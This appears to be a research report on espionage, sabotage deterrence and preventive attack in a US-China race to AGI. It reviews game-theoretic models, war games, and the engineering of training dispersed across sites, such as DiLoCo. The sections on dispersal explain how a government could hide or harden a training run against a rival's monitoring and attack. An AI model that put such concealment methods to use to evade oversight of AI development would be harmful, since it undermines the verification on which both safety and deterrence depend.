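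This will not necessarily escalate without limit. Suppose a leak leads a government to increase its secrecy by 10%. Its rival responds by increasing its spying by half as much, and each side keeps responding to the other in this way. The government's increases in secrecy are then 10%, 2.5%, about 0.6% and so on, and the total levels off near 13%. If each side instead answers every increase with a larger one, the total grows without limit. The argument therefore holds only if both sides react strongly, and nobody has measured how strongly they react.

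Secrecy also has drawbacks that may slow the cycle. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that cutting a project off from outside networks and watching its staff closely would be expensive and might drive away the best researchers. Such measures would probably also concentrate the work in one place, where a single attack could destroy it. A government worried about spies therefore has reason to use a few guarded sites, even though spreading the work across many would better protect it from missiles. Centralising research in response to espionage makes it harder for a rival to observe but easier to attack, which is close to the dangerous combination of concealment without protection.

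*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a system of sabotage threats requires security to stay within a narrow range. Projects must be secure enough to keep powerful AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. This range exists only because governments are better at breaking in than non-state groups are. A company that has just lost its secrets to a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to leave its projects open to rival governments.

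### Operations that go wrong

The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying, but AI Frontiers notes that botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. In the best-known case, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. It is unclear whether Washington and Beijing would be as tolerant of spying on AI projects.

Dispersal raises the odds that at least one spying operation fails, because it requires more of them. If each operation has a 2% chance of causing a public scandal in a given year, and failures are independent, a service that needs twelve operations, one for each of a dozen laboratories, has a 22% chance of at least one scandal. But the failures may not be independent. If all twelve operations rely on the same software flaw, one discovery could expose them together, which would make scandals rarer but larger.

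Exposed spying usually leads to arrests and diplomatic protests rather than war. A bungled operation can cause a serious crisis only if it comes at a tense moment, embarrasses leaders who cannot ignore it, or does real damage. Spying on AI projects carries a particular risk of damage because a hacker trying to copy training logs might crash the training run. This is plausible, since *The cybersecurity dilemma in a nutshell* notes that breaking a network can be easier than spying on it. A victim that found the intruder's software would probably conclude that it had been attacked.

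### How spying can calm a rivalry

Governments often fear more than they need to, and some Manhattan Project scientists concluded that their own programme had hurried because of excessive fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence. If that is correct, a good source in Beijing could help to show it.

Such a source would also make it easier to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that the leaders of an American government project keep the option of abandoning a fast path to AGI if they find compelling evidence that it is not safe. They would find it hard to use that option if they believed China was three months behind, but reliable news that it was three years behind would give them time.

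But accurate intelligence makes an attack less likely only if the government was already suspicious enough to attack. In the previous section's example of a project in a few vulnerable buildings, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of a real bid for superintelligence is above one-third. If it initially puts the chance at 40%, it attacks unless it learns more. A spy who tells it the truth reduces the chance of an attack to 40%, because it then attacks only if the bid is real. If it initially puts the chance at 10%, it wouldn't attack without a spy, and having one raises the chance of an attack from zero to 10%.

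That calculation leaves out deterrence, which gives the country being spied on a reason not to make a bid that spies would discover. It still helps explain how sensible people can disagree about spying. Those who think the two governments already exaggerate the race expect intelligence to reassure them, while those who think the governments underestimate the danger expect it to alarm them.

Abstaining from espionage is probably not a realistic option anyway. Delaney expects China to monitor American development closely, and doubts that American companies will be secure enough to prevent it. He infers that China's beliefs about whether American superintelligence would leave it powerless will closely match the facts. But he adds that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead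 to superintelligence. Even accurate intelligence on American test results might not worry people who think the approach is a dead end.

Even if American and Chinese intelligence services will spy on each other's AI projects regardless of what anyone recommends, their governments can still choose how they do it. An informant who reports on schedules threatens the victim less than software that can shut down a cluster. But the victim has only the intruder's word about which kind of spying it has failed to detect.

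### Why both leaks and good security could be dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman criticise proposals for an American race to superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind such a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way around nuclear deterrence, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that, under these assumptions, the United States gains little by racing if China can keep pace by stealing the American project's results. If China cannot steal them, it faces permanent insecurity and may attack before the project succeeds.

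They consider three ways war might be avoided. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide how close it was, but it would have to disguise its energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of its researchers, which they think is unlikely to work. Or China might expect to win the race itself and so see no need for war. That requires a very close contest, in which the United States would risk losing if it slowed down for safety.

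The argument depends on China being able to see the project's progress without being able to copy its methods. Dispersing the project could weaken the argument, because it makes the methods more likely to leak and the project harder to follow and destroy. A dispersed American project might therefore lose its lead without provoking an attack.

Espionage can also succeed only in part. A thief may get last year's methods, or a model that it lacks the chips to run. If progress is gradual, a country that copies its rival's work six months late stays roughly level. If AI research accelerates very quickly, those six months could be decisive, and China might attack a project whose secrets it had been stealing for years. Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive advantage would probably require such rapid progress, because slower progress would give rivals time to steal the results or intervene. Under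 their own assumptions, espionage is therefore least reliable as a way of keeping pace when falling behind would be most dangerous.

### Whether uncertainty itself is the danger

In all of these arguments, someone acts on a fear about a project. Kreps favours a faster, more open race because she thinks the uncertainty behind such fears is more dangerous than the arrival of AGI. She compares the wait for AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI will take another 15 to 30 years, as she assumes, reaching it sooner would shorten the dangerous period. She also hopes AGI could simulate crises and warn leaders how a rival might interpret their actions.

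Kreps's proposal includes enough openness for governments and leading companies to follow each other's progress through published test results, computing power and energy use. The proposal depends mostly on this openness, because a fast race in secret would leave less time to correct mistakes. She accepts that a state that opened up alone could be at a disadvantage. Brundage disagrees with her about speed, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. He also predicts that AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten.

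Spying is a poor substitute for the openness she wants. Published results give both sides the same facts, and each side knows the other has them. A spy's report informs only the government that receives it. The country being spied on cannot be sure the other side has noticed its restraint, so it may keep preparing against a rival that no longer fears it.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") draws on past shifts of power and the spread of nuclear weapons. It concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

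### Which beliefs make an attack likely

Many of these disagreements depend on what leaders believe about AGI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine when a government would attack to avoid an unfavourable change in the balance of power. Using three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions, which are based on theory and scenarios because no country has yet faced a rival on the verge of AGI.

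According to the study, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. The study considers four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

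Espionage can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to attack preventively. Successful theft suggests that no lead will last, which gives the country that is behind less reason to attack. But access to a rival's network makes preventive action more likely to work, and each discovered intrusion may strengthen the belief that conflict is coming anyway. Dispersing AI research reduces the chance that an attack would work, but if it also lets one country get far ahead unnoticed, its rival could face a sudden shift in power when it finds out.

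Theft may reassure the follower, but the finding about monopolies suggests that it could also put the follower in danger. A country that already had AGI might catch a rival stealing the weights and conclude that its monopoly would end within weeks. According to Burdette and Demelash's analysis, an attack is relatively more likely when a country expects its monopoly to end soon.

RAND exercises offer a little evidence that beliefs about lasting advantage matter. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Because the participants were advising on a hypothetical situation, this is better evidence of how a belief shapes advice than of what a president would do.

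### How to tell the calming effect from the escalating one

If spying calms a rivalry, a government's estimates of its rival should become less extreme soon after it gains a good source. The government should then slow its own AI programme or treat its plans for sabotage as less urgent. Internal documents could show these changes. Peace alone would not prove that spying had a calming effect, since a well-informed government might never have intended to attack.

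Escalation should come after the victim discovers the spying. If Buchanan's reasoning applies to AI, victims should respond more harshly to an intruder who could have stopped a training run than to one who copied documents of equal value. If they respond the same way to both, the theft probably angers them more than the possibility of sabotage. In a spiral of secrecy, a discovery would lead to new restrictions and then to more attempts to get around them, whereas an end to the attempts would mean the restrictions had worked.

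These patterns are hard to interpret because governments spy more when relations are already bad. Spying and hostility would therefore rise together even if spying did not cause hostility. The most useful cases are chance discoveries of spying, such as those caused by a defection or a programming mistake that exposes a hidden tool, because their timing depends little on the state of the rivalry.

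The public record is also biased towards cases in which spying led to escalation. A failed operation can make headlines the next day, while a spy's correction of a mistaken estimate may stay classified for decades. A shortage of public examples of spying calming a rivalry is therefore weak evidence that it rarely does.

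## Formal models and war games of the choice to spy, sabotage or wait

The public record of spying is thin and one-sided, so researchers also study hypothetical cases. In a formal model, the researcher specifies what each side knows and wants, then calculates its best choice. In a war game, people play the governments and make the choices themselves. Both methods help identify the assumptions an attack depends on, but neither can predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

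### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a threatening AI project. Its sensors, which here include satellites, informants and hackers, either raise an alarm or don't. If the rival's work is concentrated at one site, the sensors detect a threatening project 90% of the time and raise a false alarm about a harmless one 5% of the time.

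Of 1,000 governments in this position, 200 would face a threatening project, and 180 of them would get an alarm. The other 800 would face a harmless project, and 40 of them would also get an alarm. A government that gets an alarm should therefore put the chance of a threat at 82% (180 out of 220). One that gets no alarm should put it at about 3% (20 out of 780).

Now suppose that the rival spreads the work over many sites and companies. The sensors detect only 50% of threatening projects, and they raise false alarms about 20% of harmless ones, because ordinary computing at many sites is easy to mistake for part of a larger project. Of the 1,000 governments, 100 now get a correct alarm and 160 get a false one. An alarm raises the chance of a threat to only 38%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to only 14%.

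By the earlier rule, attacking is worthwhile when q × s × L is greater than K. Here q is the chance of a threat, s the chance that an attack stops the project, L the loss avoided and K the cost of attacking. Dividing by sL gives a threshold:

q > K/(sL)

If attacks always work (s = 1) and cost half as much as the loss they avoid (K/L = 0.5), the threshold is 50%. The government attacks a concentrated project after an alarm but leaves a dispersed one alone, because even an alarm raises q to only 38%. If an attack costs a tenth as much as the loss (K/L = 0.1), the threshold is 10%. The government still attacks a concentrated project only after an alarm, but it attacks a dispersed one with or without an alarm, because q is always at least 14%.

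Dispersal may also make attacks less likely to work. If s falls to 0.4, a threshold of 50% becomes 125%, which no probability can exceed, so the government never attacks. A threshold of 10% becomes 25%, and the government attacks only after an alarm. In 62% of those attacks, the project is harmless.

| Rival's project | Costly attack (K/L = 0.5) | Cheap attack (K/L = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, attacks always work | Attacks 90% of threatening and 5% of harmless projects | Attacks 90% of threatening and 5% of harmless projects |
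| Dispersed, attacks always work | Never attacks | Always attacks |
| Dispersed, attacks work 40% of the time | Never attacks | Attacks 50% of threatening and 20% of harmless projects |

As in the previous section's example, better intelligence can prevent an attack or cause one. The government gains a similar amount from spying in both cases. Suppose L is 100, attacks always work, and spies could make the sensors as good as they were against a concentrated project. If each attack loses the government only 10, it currently attacks every time. With better sensors it would attack 22% of the time, losing an average of 2.2 from attacks and another 2 from threatening projects that it missed. Spying therefore reduces its average loss by 5.8 and spares nearly all the harmless projects. If each attack loses it much more, the government currently never attacks and loses 20 on average. Better sensors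 reduce this loss by 7, to 13, but raise the chance of an attack from zero to 22%.

The rival would respond to these odds too. The percentages in the table are d and f in the earlier deterrence formula, (1 − ds)G < (d − f)C, where G is what the rival gains from success and C is what it loses in an attack. If G is 100 and C is 50, a rival with a concentrated project holds back, because the left side is 10 and the right is 42.5. A rival with a dispersed project that attacks stop 40% of the time goes ahead, even if attacking has little downside for the attacker, because the left side is 80 and the right is 15. Dispersal should therefore make a real bid more likely, and a government that still assumes a 20% chance of one is underestimating the danger.

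The example leaves this out because the 20% is fixed. Game theory can include it by analysing both sides' choices together. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own.

### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster.

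A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, measures how much ability matters. When μ is small, a team can easily overtake an abler one by cutting its own precautions.

In equilibrium, the chance of a disaster is:

- 1 − μ/(en) if no team knows any team's ability, including its own;
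- 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if each team knows only its own ability;
- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if every team knows everyone's ability.

These formulas hold when μ is fairly small, and Armstrong and colleagues give others for larger values. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of a disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's ability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

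When abilities are public, the second-place team could catch up by cutting its precautions, so the leader cuts its own until catching up is no longer worth the risk. With e at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 keeps a safety level of only 0.3, so the race ends in disaster 70% of the time. When teams know only their own ability, weak teams take the largest risks, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.

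Sarah Kreps argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that uncertainty is the greater danger. Her claim and this result seem to conflict, but they can both be true because they concern different dangers. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cause accidents through haste and cannot attack, sabotage or steal from one another, whereas Kreps worries about governments that can do all three.

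Their result is also a poor guide to spying because all the teams get the same accurate information at no cost. A spy informs only one side, often late and with mistakes. Even in their model, more information can lower the risk. With two teams, and both e and μ at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own ability and 67% if all abilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more when enmity is low and ability matters little, and keep their knowledge private otherwise, but they note that secrecy can also hinder the trust that agreements need.

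The number of teams can matter more than what they know. In the example with e at 1 and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 60% if nobody knows anything, and to about 67% in the other two cases. A company that spreads its work over many sites still counts as one team, while a dozen competing firms in one country count as twelve. Armstrong and colleagues probably exaggerate the effect by assuming the same enmity between every pair of teams. An American firm is likely to mind losing to another American firm less than the US government minds losing to China.

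They conclude that merging teams would usually reduce the danger. Splitting them up would help only in unusual situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow forget what they knew about each other.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) objects that this model leaves out why the players invest in the race at all. It also cites later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which changing what players know can promote cooperation, which is another reason not to assume that information is always dangerous.

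### When both sides choose sabotage

Abraham and colleagues propose a simpler model, in which two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate at the expense of safety. Exactly one country gets there first. If the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risks of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate, even when both would be better off if neither did. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes both countries have the same information and judge the risks and benefits alike, so it cannot represent a rival whose AI work is hard to observe.

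*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026, RAND) adds sabotage to the choices. Its basic game is a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium both adopt a policy of sabotage.

An example with invented payoffs, not Root's, shows how this can happen. If the two countries leave each other alone, each gets 3. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 1 and, if it works, moves 2 from the victim to the saboteur. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 1. If both sabotage, each gets 2. Each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up worse off than if they had left each other alone.

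If dispersal makes sabotage work only 40% of the time, the saboteur gains 0.8 on average, less than the 1 it gives up by trying, so both countries do best to leave each other alone. Mazarr doubts that either country could stop the other's AI programme without nuclear weapons, which implies that the true chance of success is low. But a low chance is enough if the stakes are high. If successful sabotage gained the saboteur 10 instead of 2, a 40% chance would be worth 4, and both countries would return to sabotage.

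In later versions, Root adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and destabilising "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough. He finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish a player who cheated in an earlier round. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that this could fail between states because they can hold each other to account only if they will have later chances to respond, and a country with overwhelming AI power might not leave its rivals any.

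In the equilibrium of Root's basic game, both countries sabotage each other, whereas under MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary. The threat can bring peace only if each country can tell when its rival has stopped, and the factors Root adds to his basic game do not include how well each side can see the other's projects. His additions therefore do not show whether dispersal would push the two countries from a standoff into continual sabotage.

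The last version of his game includes risks to everyone, such as misuse of AI, systems that do not do what their makers intend, and the spread of the technology to others. As these risks accumulate, the two countries may have reason to cooperate to stop AGI from spreading, which would give them a shared interest in being able to see each other's projects.

Models of a race usually need a defined end point. Armstrong and colleagues' race ends with the first AI, and Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will clearly develop AGI before the other. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), divides the race into four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it, but warns that these may blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable. A government might then order sabotage to stop a rival from reaching AGI when the rival had already done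 so. This mistake would be more likely if the rival's programme were dispersed, because one firm could reach AGI while foreign agencies were watching another.

### Reassuring a rival about intentions

A government that cannot see a rival's project might still tolerate it if it trusted the rival's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines whether the United States could earn such trust. In its game, the American government may or may not want to exploit overwhelming AI power, and an adversary does not know which. The United States can send a signal, and the adversary then decides whether to start a preventive war.

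A signal reassures the adversary only if an aggressive government would not send it too. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from exploiting dominance and lose 30 in reputation from breaking a public promise of restraint. It would make the promise, wait until it was dominant, and then break it. The promise is informative only if the government would lose more than 100 by breaking it. A goodwill gesture that requires giving up 30 in advance does not help either, because an aggressive government would accept that loss for the chance to gain 100.

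Penalties that seem large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, which the paper calls the power shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if doing so appeared to benefit the United States. Intentions can also change, which creates a type shift problem. Governments lose elections, and the people in them may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach, but standard models of signalling assume that a government is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way.

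The paper therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its advantage later. If it is certain that only the United States will acquire such power, a credible commitment would be difficult, according to the paper, and would probably require technical breakthroughs and major policy changes.

Restraint becomes more practical if the adversary doubts that AI can provide overwhelming power, that the United States is close to getting it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the adversary expects any American advantage to be temporary, the reassurance only has to last until it catches up. The United States only needs to keep the adversary's fear below the level at which war looks worthwhile.

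The invented example at the start of this section shows how much this could help. Suppose that an alarm indicates only that a project would give its owner dominance, and that the loss occurs only if the owner abuses it. For a cheap attack on the dispersed project that works 40% of the time, the threshold for attacking is a 25% chance of the loss. The chance of dominance after an alarm is 38%. If the adversary thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner would abuse its power, the chance of the loss is 23%, and the adversary does not attack. With the concentrated project, the chance of dominance after an alarm is 82% and the threshold is 10%. Because this project is easier to see and destroy, its owner needs much more trust to be safe from attack, and would have to convince the adversary that the chance of abuse was below about 12%.

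Dispersal among companies also makes signalling harder, since a government's promise may not appear to bind them. The paper argues that the distinction between company and state may matter little to an adversary. It cites research finding that Chinese military researchers writing about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google-owned DeepMind, consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If they still think this way, they would hold Washington responsible for a breakthrough at a private company even if Washington had not known about it. A promise of restraint would then have to cover companies whose work the government may not fully understand.

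### What players did in war games

Formal models assume that governments work out their best choice, while war games can show how people choose when rushed, confused or suspicious. The game with the most published evidence on AI espionage is Intelligence Rising, in which states and companies compete to develop "radically transformative" AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

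Two teams of players represent states and two represent technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its AI research effort and chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and hard, soft and cyber power.

Hacking was widespread, especially for espionage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2024 preprint describes the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets as one of the most common events in all the games. Teams had only two policy actions per turn, so spying meant giving up something else, such as a diplomatic proposal or a new regulation. But players did not face the human consequences of real espionage, such as the arrest of an informant.

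Teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, which is consistent with theft keeping the race close. Even so, the race often divided the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news report on the game, makes the weaker claim that governments that see themselves as falling behind "sometimes" resort to force. Neither account gives a count or compares games with a lot of spying to games with little, so they do not show whether espionage made force more likely.

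The findings come from an independent specialist's structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, who relied on memory. Their recollections are reasonable evidence that a pattern occurred repeatedly, but weak evidence of how often. The facilitators also helped design the game and decided the results of players' actions. They became more worried about military conflict over AI over the years, which could have influenced their later rulings.

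The game is mainly a teaching tool, and its players were not the people who would make these decisions. Players in later years already knew more about AI risk, which may have changed how they played. Even American players found it hard to switch between portraying presidents of different parties, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders deserve particular caution.

RAND's exercises come closer to the setting of a real decision. According to RAND, participants play senior officials of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the president. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios across the whole series, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. The runs totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per run.

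Six of RAND's runs used the Two Moonshots scenario, which Predd and colleagues describe. The scenario begins with reports from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company claims to have reached a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

The players mainly wanted to understand what was happening. They had to judge whether China's schedule was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended slowing its progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried most about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding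 with Beijing. Players working from the same intelligence could therefore recommend opposite policies, which suggests that better spying alone would not settle such disagreements.

The scenario starts after American intelligence has detected the programme. A source near the leadership might reveal a programme on this scale, however widely the work was spread, but might not reveal a breakthrough at one of many Chinese firms. The exercise can therefore suggest what officials might do with a warning, but not whether they would receive one. It also has no Chinese team, so it cannot show how China might misread the American response.

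RAND also ran seven games about attacks on AI infrastructure. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players faced a Chinese campaign that exploited American anger about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks. The players struggled to work out who was responsible and agree on a response in time for it to be useful. If real governments were as slow, a saboteur would have less retaliation to fear, which in the invented example means a lower K and a greater incentive to attack. But the scenario mixed sabotage with protests and foreign propaganda, and officials might find it easier to identify the culprit if several data centres failed on the same night.

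RAND's game Breakwater addresses the choice to sabotage most directly. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes it as a game about when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. RAND has only begun playing it and presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses. RAND does not list the dispersal of research among the game's main questions.

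### Why frequencies in games are not forecasts

If 20 of 43 war games ended in military force, the 47% would measure how often games with those players and rules end that way, not the chance of a real war. Playing another thousand games would make that figure more precise but wouldn't make the game more realistic. Designers start at an interesting moment and compress years into an afternoon, which leaves out the long periods when governments do nothing. Players know that nobody will die, and some will try a bold move just to see what happens.

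Games are better suited to comparisons. Researchers could give half the groups a rival with one large AI site and the other half a rival with many small ones, keep everything else the same, and see which half attacks more often. Because dispersal affects both the quality of intelligence and the chance that an attack works, they could also vary the two separately. Survey experiments on cyberattacks, covered later with the historical evidence, already vary one detail at a time.

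None of the games described here made this comparison. Intelligence Rising's scores for money and power do not measure how widely a team has spread its research, and none of the twelve recurring themes its facilitators identified concerns how a project is laid out. Researchers would also need about 40 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attacks from 30% of games to 60%, and Intelligence Rising took nearly four years to reach 43 games in total.

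AI could play that many games quickly, but the results might reflect the designers' instructions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players control Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long border dispute. They expected escalation because of earlier studies, according to their account in the defence and security publication War on the Rocks. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and staged no demonstrations.

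League and Dawson then changed Red's aims instead of its weapons. The players had previously set their own agendas, but League and Dawson now explicitly ordered Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Such an order partly determines the outcome in advance, as would telling players to win the race in a game about AI sabotage.

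## Engineering evidence: can one training run be spread over many sites?

The models and war games assume dispersal is possible. Dispersing a single training run is a technical problem, because all the chips have to keep working on the same set of weights.

### Why the chips normally sit together

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. The list of proposed changes is called the gradient. To speed up training, the developer gives each of several groups of chips a copy of the model and divides the batch among them, which engineers call data parallelism. The groups must average their gradients before any group updates its copy, or the copies would diverge.

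A gradient contains one number for every weight, so each message is as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and took about 235,000 steps to train. Over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second (Mbps), each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. Connections between servers in a modern data centre are several thousand times faster.

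The other problem is that, in ordinary training, every group of chips has to wait when one group is late or broken. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of a million chips has a failure about every 30 seconds.

### How DiLoCo cuts the traffic

Most recent progress builds on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges anything with the others. One round works as follows:

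1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Site m subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives its total change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M, where M is the number of sites.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

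Suppose one weight starts at 5.0 and two sites move it to 4.6 and 4.8. They have lowered it by 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.3, so simple averaging would set the weight to 4.7. DiLoCo's second optimizer also has momentum, so it moves the weight further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Douillard and his co-workers found that this gives much better models than simple averaging.

The sites now communicate once every H steps instead of every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. If each message is also compressed by a factor of c, the average traffic per training step is

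size of the model ÷ (H × c)

In the original experiments, training across eight sites matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the DeepSeek example, H = 500 would cut the time from 5,000 years to 10, which is still far too slow, so developers also compress the messages.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large run in which each site compresses its changes by a factor of 146 before sending them. The site divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each rounded value and 12 bits for its position. This reduces a block from 131,072 bits to 896. The site saves whatever it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes that keep pointing the same way are eventually sent. With H at 30, average traffic per step falls by a factor of more than 4,000.

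These savings can make the final model worse, because each site adapts its copy to its own data during the local steps, and the average of several good models is not always a good model. More local steps and more sites both worsen the problem. Using measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI estimates that a developer using eight sites instead of one needs 1.5 times as much computing power to get the same model. If the requirement kept growing by that factor with each eightfold increase in sites, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much. That would be expensive, but a government that badly wanted to hide a project might accept the expense.

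### Surviving delays and failures

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because every site still sends its whole update at once and then waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips go on training. This lowers the peak and avoids most of the waiting. Combined with rounding each number to 4 bits, it cuts the bandwidth a run needs about 100-fold compared with plain data parallelism, according to Epoch AI.

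The sites still have to keep pace with each other, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each site trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived. In most of the experiments, the program needed fragments from only one site to proceed, though it waited briefly for others if there was time. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later by copying up-to-date weights from another.

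The researchers tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With the work divided among eight groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful training. With conventional training, they spent 58%, even with software that let the run continue on fewer chips after a failure. The two methods produced models with 5 billion weights that did about equally well on standard tests. Training in separate groups also worked with two generations of Google chips in one run, so a developer could add older or borrowed hardware.

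Google has also tried the method over real distances. Douillard reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get from existing networks. This is good evidence that a well-equipped company can train a modest model this way, but the largest frontier models are probably more than a hundred times bigger.

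For deterrence, the tolerance of failures may matter more than the savings in traffic. It lowers s, the chance in the earlier formulas that an attack stops the project. If missiles destroyed one of eight sites, the other seven could carry on without a pause. But the simulated failures were random and usually temporary, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging targets and could hit several at once. The central program is an obvious target, though it runs on ordinary processors, so its owner could protect it or keep a spare fairly cheaply. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* instead requires only approximate agreement between the sites, and training degrades gradually when messages are late or lost. It was tested only on models with up to about a billion weights.

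None of this protects against theft, because in the usual form of DiLoCo every site holds a complete copy of the model.

### The largest runs so far

The largest well-documented training run over the public internet is Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion weights. Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together have about the computing power of 18 H100s. In each round, up to 20 participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

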